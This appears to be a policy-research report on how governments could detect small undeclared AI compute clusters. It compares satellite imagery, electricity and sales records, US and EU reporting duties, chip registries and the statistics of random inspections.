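| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large chillers or cooling towers | About 20,000 m² | Few; Epoch AI lists 99 AI sites, nearly all above 50 MW |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | About 2,000 m² | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Small or mid-sized commercial building | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
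| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus a great many other businesses |

Cooling equipment alone is enough to reveal a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. The site also needs a large grid connection or its own power station, and hundreds of people help to build it.

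A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a modest building, but its cooling is unusual for a building of that size. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of large towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look. The absence of towers is much weaker evidence that there is no cluster, because a smaller operator could use air-cooled chillers instead, as OpenAI's huge Stargate site in Texas does.

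A cluster as small as 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Many hospitals and hotels have the same model, and central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space. An analyst could therefore notice one in a satellite image and have no reason to suspect AI.

One hundred H100s fit in thirteen eight-chip servers, which occupy a few racks. Newer chips take up even less space, since one rack of 72 Blackwells counts as about 160 H100-equivalents. Vertiv sells a complete data centre of around this size in a 12-metre container, with two to six indoor cooling units connected to condensers outside. Similar packaged air-conditioning units serve 58% of American commercial floor space, so nothing on the outside distinguishes the container.

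Clusters are harder to detect below about 10 megawatts because they lack the most distinctive cooling equipment and resemble many more other buildings. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and generate fewer permits and news stories. Scher and colleagues reached much the same view, and their ratings give satellites no score for clusters of 100 chips.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from the side, but these still show only the outside of the building. They also need permission to fly over it, which a government has in its own territory but foreign inspectors may lack.

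As chips become more efficient, more computing power can go undetected in sites below 10 megawatts. Google's Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, or roughly 8,400 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in 2028, or nearly 23,000 per 10 megawatts. If satellites get no better at finding small sites, the largest cluster they are likely to miss will almost triple in computing power by then.

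This gap matters even to a regime that covers only very large training runs, because Scher and Thiergart expect such a run to be shared among groups that could have as few as 5,000 chips each.

### Clymer's image classifier

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, and tested it on sites whose power capacity was known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but there were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster, which presumably looked similar to other university buildings.

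This fits the argument about cooling equipment, but four sites are too few to show that small clusters can't be detected. A classifier that finds half of all such sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis from open research and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

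They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. This rate would matter in a real search, because even a program that wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings it examined.

### Electricity records and false alarms

Electricity companies can measure customers' power use, which satellites cannot see. Offices and shops use much more power by day than by night, whereas a busy AI cluster uses nearly the same amount around the clock. An authority could ask electricity companies to look for customers whose power use is high and steady.

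Computing clusters are harder to identify by their electricity use because many other businesses draw as much power. At 10 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, the list grows to include hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

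Koopmanschap and Barten say that millions of American electricity customers are comparable to a 100-kilowatt cluster. That must be too high if it means customers who draw 100 kilowatts continuously, because two million of them would draw 200 gigawatts, around two-fifths of US electricity use. Their source counts commercial buildings, most of which use less. A million is a more reasonable figure for customers comparable to a cluster just above the draft agreement's limit. Such a cluster, with seventeen H100s and their supporting equipment, needs about 25 kilowatts, so a million customers with that load would draw 25 gigawatts.

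Suppose a country has a million customers with this kind of load, and 100 of them are running undeclared clusters. A program that searches the electricity records flags 90% of the clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers. These numbers are invented, and a real program would probably be less accurate. The program finds 90 clusters but also flags about 10,000 cold stores, bakeries and telephone exchanges, so only about one in 112 flagged customers has a cluster.

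Twenty inspectors, each visiting two addresses a day, could check the whole list in about a year. A government that considers the danger serious could afford this, but it would search more than a hundred innocent businesses for each cluster it found. Ten clusters would remain undetected, and some owners would have time to move their servers before an inspector arrived.

Another source of evidence can greatly improve these odds. If it is as accurate as the electricity records and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, inspecting only customers flagged by both cuts the false alarms from about 10,000 to 100. The number of clusters on the list falls only from 90 to 81.

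| Evidence required for a visit | Clusters on the list | False alarms | Share of visits that find a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity records alone | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both sources, with unrelated mistakes | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| Both sources, where half of the first source's false alarms recur in the second | 81 | About 5,000 | 1.6% |

The last row shows how much depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Electricity records and overhead images are not fully independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them that way. A cold store runs refrigeration all day, so it has both a flat electrical load and large cooling units outside, and would often appear on both lists. The two sources are still worth combining, since a building that looks ordinary from above may have a suspicious electricity bill, but the improvement would probably be much smaller than in the middle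 row.

Sales records complement electricity data better because businesses such as cold stores seldom buy AI servers. Checking the records would rule out most innocent businesses and leave mainly lawful owners of one or two servers. Officials could then check whether a building uses more electricity than its recorded servers would explain. In the earlier example of an investor with three companies, records show one server at the engineering consultancy, and that server should use about 10 kilowatts. After the other two arrive in the basement, the building uses about 30 kilowatts more than it did before the consultancy bought its server, plus the electricity for extra air conditioning. That wouldn't prove that the consultancy had a covered cluster, but it would give officials a good reason to call and ask.

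*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could also help reveal hidden sites, because data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. This should work well for a building that needs its own substation, and perhaps even for a single Blackwell rack, which needs liquid cooling. It should work less well for an air-cooled H100 server, which can use equipment from any air-conditioning company.

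### Deliberate concealment and intelligence agencies

The analysis so far assumes that the owner doesn't try to hide the cluster. An owner who does could put the chips underground, disguise the cooling equipment or generate electricity on site, so that no electricity company has a record of its use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Some of these measures create other evidence. For instance, a large diesel or gas generator may need the kind of air-quality permit that Epoch AI uses to find data centres.

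A small cluster can be hidden inside another data centre. Three H100 servers would use about 0.3% of the power in a 10-megawatt building, so neither satellite images nor the electricity company's records would reveal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends checking data centres for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared clusters. The operator of an ordinary commercial data centre could also compare each customer's power use with the equipment the customer has reported.

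Intelligence agencies have methods that public researchers lack. They can intercept communications, but a training cluster sends most of its distinctive traffic between its own chips, over cables inside the building. Traffic between the site and the outside, such as downloads of training data, is lighter and more ordinary, and an owner can eliminate it by carrying data in on disks. Agencies can also detect the vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions of running equipment. Their sensors have to be close by, so they can help confirm a suspicion about an underground site but are not useful for searching a country.

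Koopmanschap and Barten admit that agencies may be able to do more than the open literature suggests, especially by combining many sources, and say that concealment needs more research. These are good reasons not to treat 10 megawatts as a fixed limit for governments. But an agency would probably spend its best resources on another state's secret project. It is much less likely to use them on an engineering company with three servers, and the law would often prevent it from investigating such a company at home.

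### Whether few loose chips would remain

Scher and colleagues expect that few loose chips will be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the covered clusters. The ownership data include 4.5 million chips without a named owner, but this does not necessarily contradict that expectation, because most of these chips are probably neither loose nor hard to trace.

The "Other" category consists largely of organisations that would appear in any official catalogue. Epoch AI thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. It also mentions computing projects backed by national governments, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Its charts also put Tesla in this category, although Tesla has publicly disclosed the equivalent of 120,000 H100s. The Chinese government could presumably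 identify the owners of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China. A chip's seller, its insurer and the tax authorities may therefore know who owns it even when the public does not.

Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar allowance, expecting further research to trace many of the 4.5 million chips and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is weak by itself, since a million H100s would make a cluster about two-thirds as powerful as the largest known data centre. It is more useful combined with satellite searches. If satellites can find any site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, someone hiding a million H100s would have to divide them among at least a hundred sites.

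Some of the remainder really is hidden. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China, equivalent to about 14% of the 3.36 million in the "Other" group. Most of the smuggled chips probably belong in that group, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers obtained them through server makers and smaller cloud companies, not from the largest buyers. Their owners have strong reason not to declare them, and the sellers' records list someone else as the buyer.

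The total also leaves out some of the chips that a small buyer is most likely to find, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022 and so omits the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021. It also doesn't subtract chips that have broken or gone out of use. The first omission makes the total too low and the second makes it too high, but nobody knows the exact size of either. An authority would face the same difficulty after compiling a real catalogue. If an owner claimed to have scrapped two old servers, officials would need proof of their destruction to know that the owner had not sold them.

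A government could do far better than Epoch AI by demanding exact records from factories, sellers and cloud companies. But to leave fewer than 1,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for, it could lose track of no more than one in 20,000. Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed, a single large customer, were off by 50,000 chips. Scher and colleagues' expectation is therefore reasonable as a percentage of all chips but probably wrong as an absolute number.

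## Duties to report a cluster in US and EU rules

Officials would have fewer unexplained chips to trace if owners had to report their clusters. The United States began requiring reports on the largest AI clusters in 2023 but dropped the requirement fifteen months later. The European Union requires reports on data centres of all kinds to track their energy use. Neither rule comes close to covering a cluster of sixteen chips, but the EU's results show how incomplete a list of self-reported sites can be.

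### The American line of 10^20 operations per second

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to make any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" report the cluster's existence, location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). This applied even if the owner never trained a model. A separate duty covered developers of the most powerful models.

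The order left Commerce to define a large cluster but set an interim definition. The machines had to be in a single data centre, with links of more than 100 gigabits per second between them and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The links could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the threshold was

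10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

This is about 6,300 times the draft agreement's limit of sixteen. That many H100s would cost about $3.5 billion in eight-chip servers at $280,000 each, and would draw about 150 megawatts with their supporting equipment.

The order did not specify the length of the numbers to use when measuring a chip's speed. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the threshold would be only about 50,500 chips. Chip makers also advertise a higher speed that relies on sparsity, a technique for skipping some multiplications by zero. Using that speed would halve the threshold again, to about 25,000. Whether someone with 40,000 H100s had to report them therefore depended on which speed applied.

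An owner could also stay outside the interim definition by splitting the chips between two buildings. If two neighbouring data centres each held 60,000 H100s, neither would reach the threshold at 16-bit speed, even with a fast link between them. The draft agreement avoids this problem by counting chips in different buildings as one cluster if a fast link connects them.

### A quarterly duty that never took effect

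Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. According to *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, nobody has to respond under the existing regulations until BIS sends them a survey. BIS therefore could not use the survey to find owners it did not already know about.

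In September 2024 BIS proposed an automatic reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone who acquired a large cluster, or planned to within six months, would have to notify BIS by email on the next quarterly date. BIS would then send questions, and the owner would have 30 days to answer. An owner with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. Advance notice is a good idea for any reporting regime because inspectors could visit a site before the chips were running.

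BIS also proposed a different definition. It dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, which would have stopped owners from avoiding the duty by splitting a cluster between two buildings with a fast enough link. But it raised the required link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It specified that owners should count computing speed without sparsity, but still didn't choose between 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

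The proposal focused much more on models than on clusters. It listed topics that BIS's questions had to cover, including training plans, the security of finished models and the results of safety tests. The list omitted a cluster's location and computing power, even though the executive order required owners to report them. BIS could have asked about them anyway, because the list was not exhaustive.

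BIS estimated that at most fifteen companies, all large technology companies, exceeded its thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That averages 333 hours per company if all fifteen report and 1,000 if only five do, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) gives 333 as the maximum. The Chamber's members thought BIS had underestimated the work, which would involve engineers, lawyers and staff who forecast customer demand, and the Chamber asked for annual reports instead. Most of this work would probably have come from the questions about models. Reporting an address and a number of chips should take a small owner an hour or two.

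The Chamber also asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster after the first report. This matters for monitoring because a single report does not show whether the chips are still there two years later. An owner could report a cluster honestly and then sell the servers one at a time to buyers who do not report them.

*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed letting BIS request additional reports between the quarterly dates and giving employees and outsiders a way to report voluntarily. The second proposal is particularly useful because it could reveal clusters that their owners don't report.

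President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The quarterly reporting duty would have become section 702.7 of BIS's survey regulations, but on 20 July 2026 the official online text, the eCFR's *National Security Industrial Base Regulations*, still ended at section 702.6.

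BIS's power to send surveys comes from the Defense Production Act, not the revoked order, so a later administration could use it again. But it would be a weak basis for a permanent regime, because most powers under the Act expire unless Congress renews them (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would extend them to 2031.

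The penalties are also weak. If a company ignores a survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Wilful failure to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply*. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine would be negligible for the owner of a $3.5 billion cluster. The wording also leaves a gap, because the duty to answer, as BIS publishes it, falls on people who receive a survey or other request, and an owner who never notified BIS might never receive one. Prosecutors could perhaps have relied on the Act itself, but a regime meant to find undeclared clusters should explicitly make failure to notify an offence.

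### The EU's line of 500 kilowatts

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. This figure is the total rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, excluding cooling. Operators report to a national scheme if their country has one and otherwise directly to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and the deadline is now 15 May.

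The report lists the data centre's owner and operator, its municipality, the month it opened, its installed power and floor area, and its electricity and water use. National governments can see the reports from their own territory and the Commission can see them all, but both must keep the details of individual sites confidential. The public gets only national and EU totals.

An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would power 400 H100s if the data centre contained nothing else. Storage and network equipment would use some of that power. The EU threshold is therefore about 1/250 of the American one but 25 times the draft agreement's. Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues used for their cluster limit, 400 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's main limit, in 29 days.

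Newer chips weaken the EU's 500-kilowatt limit further. If a Blackwell rack draws 130 kilowatts, 500 kilowatts would supply about 600 H100-equivalents. Regulators would have to lower an electricity-based limit regularly to keep covering the same amount of computing. A limit based on computing speed, like the draft agreement's, at least avoids this problem.

The reports would be of limited use for finding AI chips. They include a measure of server capacity, but the Commission's consultants warn that it may not capture servers built around graphics processors. In colocation data centres, where customers install their own machines, the operator of the building must report, and it may collect figures from its customers anonymously. If the investor with three H100 servers rented space in a 10-megawatt colocation centre, the database would include the building but not the investor or the chips.

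Reporting is also slow. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so a data centre that opened in January 2025 did not have to appear in the database until 15 May 2026. This delay is reasonable for energy statistics, but the operator of a prohibited cluster could finish a training run, sell the chips and close the site before the first report was due.

### Who reported, and who did not

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts 770 reports for the first reporting period against an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35%. The share varied greatly between countries.

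| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries provided no usable data. Germany's high share is notable because its national law sets a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, enough to power about 240 H100s.

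The estimate of 2,199 data centres includes an unknown number below 500 kilowatts, most of which had no duty to report, so it does not follow that 65% of operators broke the law. Only 608 of the 770 reports came from sites known to exceed the threshold. The consultants took their estimates mainly from a commercial directory that data centres join voluntarily, supplemented by data from national industry associations. For Germany, they give 456 data centres in one table and 529 in another, which draws on a different directory. No member state could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory.

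Many of the missing reports probably had innocent causes. The scheme was new, and some operators reported late or had trouble uploading their data. Colocation operators often lacked figures for their customers' equipment, or had contracts that stopped them from sharing it. Operators were also under little pressure to report. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to do so. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many owners would deliberately hide a cluster. But if honest operators with large, conspicuous buildings fail to report this often, a government cannot treat absence from such a database as a sign of concealment.

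The reports that did arrive contain obvious errors. The average data centre reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, but that equipment used an average of 15.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant 1,760 kilowatts. Equipment that ran at a tenth of its rated power would be a very poor investment. The medians are much more plausible, at 1,287 kilowatts installed and about 610 in use, so a few operators probably entered their installed power in the wrong unit. Comparing two numbers from the same report can catch a mistake like this, but a dishonest operator would make the numbers agree, and only the electricity company's meter could show that both were false.

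### The 2026 revision

In July 2026 the Commission published revised draft rules that would give each data centre a public sustainability label, graded from A to G. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft keeps the 500-kilowatt threshold and lets smaller sites take part voluntarily. The first labels would be due by 15 August 2027, if the member states and the European Parliament did not object.

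Public labels would, as a side effect, help monitoring, because neighbours, journalists and former employees could notice that a large data centre had no label and ask why. The draft would also require operators to measure the electricity use of computing equipment at each rack. An operator could then see if one customer's rack drew ten times as much power as the others, but the database would receive only the site's total.

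The draft would exempt data centres that support defence and civil protection. This makes sense for an energy label but would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, where a secret government project is one of the main concerns. The Commission would have to consider by the end of 2028 whether to have some of the reported data certified or audited, so for at least the first year or two it would mostly rely on operators to report accurately.

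### What a declaration achieves

A reporting duty lets officials identify honest owners at little cost. Many owners of small clusters would declare them without objection if they knew the rule and had a form to fill in. Officials could then remove those addresses from their lists of suspicious sites, compiled from electricity and sales records, and focus their visits on the rest.

The duty also lets prosecutors prove an offence without knowing what the buyer intended. An inspector needs to show only that the cluster exceeded the limit and that the owner had not declared it by the deadline. The investor with three servers could still claim to have bought them for three separate businesses, but that would be no defence once they had run undeclared in one basement past the deadline. A short deadline, perhaps two weeks, would also help informants. A technician who connected the third server could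 ask the authority whether the site was on its list, without having to judge what the machines were for.

None of this reveals an owner who does not report. Scher and Thiergart propose pairing self-reports with physical inspections, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This would expose an owner who declared 100 chips and had 150, but it would not help inspectors find a building that nobody had declared.

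To find undeclared clusters, officials need a second record that does not come from the owner. Suppose a country has 1,000 clusters above the limit and owners declare 900 of them. If officials can identify 800 of the 1,000 from sales records, and 720 of those are declared, they have 80 undeclared clusters to visit. They can also estimate how many they are still missing. The sales records included 720 of the 900 declared clusters, or 80%. If they also included 80% of the undeclared ones, there are 100 undeclared clusters in total, and 20 are in neither record.

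Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. It works only if the marked animals are as easy to catch as the others. Owners who hide a cluster from the authorities will probably also try to keep it out of the sales records. If there were 100 undeclared clusters, and the records contained only 35 of them but 765 of the declared ones (85%), officials would estimate that there were 35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41, undeclared clusters.

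The American threshold largely avoided this problem because outsiders can find sites with 100,000 H100s and could have checked the owners' reports against what they found. For the same reason, the reports would have revealed few unknown sites. An independent record is more necessary for a cluster of seventeen chips, but also harder to get. The most useful record would start before the buyer has any control over it, for example by tracking each chip from the factory onwards.

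## Proposals to register every AI chip

A chip registry would keep a record of each chip from the factory until it is scrapped. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them. They count the draft by Scher and colleagues among the seven, although it leaves out loose chips.

### The original proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes its chip-owner directory as part of a larger scheme for checking how companies use their chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the training runs the owner declared. A random sample proves little if the owner has a secret stock of chips, so the inspectors would first need a complete list of chips and their owners.

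Later in 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry for the narrower purpose of enforcing export rules, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. They argued that BIS could not enforce the rules well because it could not reliably tell where exported chips were supposed to be. Exporters would supply this information under a licence that BIS would normally grant, and owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick chips at random and require their owners to produce them at short notice.

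In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a chip registry as its first stage. Auditors would later begin random checks of the registry, and the last recorded owner would be responsible for any missing chip. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips. Finally, members would stop selling large quantities of chips to countries that did not accept international safeguards.

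None of these proposals would register every AI chip. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they own only a small fraction of data-centre chips. CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips only, and suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. Belfield's proposal covers only state-of-the-art chips. These limits make sense in proposals aimed at clusters of thousands of chips, but they leave out purchases that could make up a small cluster. The investor who bought an eight-chip server through each of three companies would have made three exempt purchases. A registry meant to catch small clusters would have to be stricter than the best-known designs.

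### What governments have adopted since

No government has built such a registry. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still described a central list of serial numbers and owners as something BIS could create. The closest American equivalent covers only "Data Center Validated End Users", which are data centres that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. They must report to BIS twice a year and keep inventory logs, which the general record-keeping rules for exports do not require.

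Congress may go further by letting the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of advanced AI chips abroad, as Huizenga (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under the amendment, the department could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The amendment is a version of the Chip Security Act, which mainly aims to verify where exported chips are. In mid-November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

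Huizenga's text allows the department to keep a record but does not require one. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so even if the department recorded every chip the text covers, it would have no record of three servers in an American basement.

### A chip's entries from factory to scrap

The first entry would identify the chip. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read by eye or electronically. Someone could forge a visible number, but the H100 also has secret cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into it during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An inspector could send a random number to a chip that is switched on, and the chip's reply would prove that it had the right key. A physical unclonable function, a circuit that uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, could also identify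 the chip, but this needs more research.

The manufacturer would report each chip's number, model, speed and memory. Officials would also have to account for the wafers, the silicon discs manufacturers cut into chips, because one missing wafer could become dozens of unregistered chips. If any wafers disappeared on the way to the packaging plant, Shavit would hold responsible the last company that had them.

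A new chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. The registry should change the owner's name only when the buyer confirms the purchase. Until then, the seller would remain responsible for the chip, giving them a reason to insist on the buyer's real name. The buyer would also give the address where the chip will be kept. To save work, a server maker could link the eight chips in a server to one number, and later owners would need to report only that number.

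The same double confirmation would work for second-hand sales. But the original proposals focus on changes of owner, and to find clusters, a registry would also have to require owners to report when they move a chip without selling it. Otherwise a company could bring three servers from three offices into one building without having to report the move.

Repairs would require regular updates to the registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the owners of the world's 20.2 million AI chips would replace about 91,000 a year. The company that receives a faulty chip should confirm its arrival, since an owner could otherwise report a working chip as broken and keep it.

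An owner could also evade the registry by falsely reporting a chip as lost or destroyed. Shavit would have officials investigate any owner who lost a large number of chips, but a small illegal cluster needs only seventeen chips, and several owners could each report a few missing. A stricter rule would keep a chip's entry open until an approved recycler confirmed its destruction.

### How the totals would reveal a new cluster

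With these entries, officials could add up the chips at each address and those each person controls. They would look for totals that exceeded the draft agreement's limits on speed or memory but did not match a declared cluster. The table covers the investor with three companies.

| Event | Largest registered total at one address | Registered total for the investor |
|---|---|---|
| The first company registers its server | 8 | 8 |
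| The other two companies register theirs | 8 | 24 |
| The investor moves all three to one basement and reports it | 24 | 24 |
| The investor moves them and reports nothing | 8 | 24 |

The investor's total reaches 24 while the servers are still in separate offices, so officials could ask about them before a cluster exists. If the investor conceals the move, the address total doesn't help. Officials would then need to know who controls each company, which the chip's manufacturer can't tell them.

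Totalling chips by address would also cause false alarms, because a commercial data centre may house hundreds of customers with one server each. Each registry entry would therefore need to include the customer's name and preferably the room.

Totals by owner are particularly useful against someone who spreads chips over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that training is less efficient when the chips are far apart, so the same project needs more of them. If a registry covers most of the world's chips, spreading them out is therefore a poor way to evade it, and the evader would need smuggled or unregistered chips instead.

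### Why registration can begin at the source

Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips in 2024, according to Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. Most other designers rent out access to their chips instead of selling them. The American government could therefore register almost all new chips for sale by working with two or three companies. Belfield thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

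This is unusually few for a controlled technology. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, and only three firms make the memory. Officials could compare these companies' figures and would notice if Nvidia registered fewer chips than TSMC had packaged. Koopmanschap and Barten found no cluster size at which tracking from the factory stops working, and point out that governments could halt production in the worst case.

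But this advantage mostly disappears after the first few sales. Three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, supply a scattered network of much smaller resellers. A registry could count new chips almost exactly, but its entries would probably become less reliable each time a chip changed hands. It would also miss chips from manufacturers outside the agreement, so a registry based on Belfield's six companies would not include Huawei's.

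A purely American registry would also have difficulty covering sales between foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report their sales to the US government. The United States could expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which it claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that did not report, but allies would probably object. An international agreement would largely avoid this problem because each member could collect reports on its own territory.

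### What random inspections can detect

Inspectors can test a large registry without looking at every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a randomly chosen chip is where it should be with probability 1 − f. The chance that n such chips are all in place is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are missing, the probability that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 checks would work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000, provided 1% were missing in both cases.

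CNAS applied this formula to a stock of 1 million exported chips. BIS would need to check 229 chips for a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing. To have that chance in every six-month period, it would need to check about 460 chips a year, which CNAS rounds to one in every 2,000.

If small clusters are a concern, however, the number of missing chips matters, whatever their share of the total. The table applies the same reasoning to all 20.2 million AI chips, assuming that inspectors never check the same chip twice. It uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

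| Missing chips | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Inspectors needed for one round a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 46 |
| 100 | 460,000 | 460 |
| 17 | 2.6 million | 2,600 |

To find one missing group of seventeen chips, inspectors would have to check about one in eight. At CNAS's estimate of $200 per check, one round would cost over $500 million, more than the administration has requested for all of BIS in 2027. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

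Shavit's calculations for finding illegal training runs follow the same pattern. If the world had 10 million chips, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks a year to catch a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP. They would need 2.4 million to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which used about 3×10^23 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, they would need about 760,000 to catch a run at the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

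A small owner is therefore very unlikely to be inspected. If BIS checked one chip in 2,000 each year, the chance that it would pick any of the investor's 24 chips would be 1 − (1,999/2,000)^24, or 1.2%.

Even then, someone would have to visit the basement. CNAS suggests saving money by having owners mail the selected chip to a government office instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, which would show that the chip had not left the country. The investor could pass this check by taking a chip out of a server in the basement and mailing it in. Mail-in checks are a good way to look for smuggling, but they cannot show that three servers are in the same room.

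It would be better to inspect a random sample of small owners. If a country had 10,000 small owners and inspectors visited 500 a year, each owner would have a 5% annual chance of a visit, or about 19% over four years. That might deter some people, especially if the fine were twice the value of the hardware.

Random visits can also measure how many small owners' servers are missing. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen servers and found them all in place, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. This would be a cheap, direct test of Scher and colleagues' expectation that few loose chips will be unaccounted for. The missing servers could still form many small clusters. If small owners had 30,000 servers altogether, 1% would be 300, enough for a hundred clusters of three.

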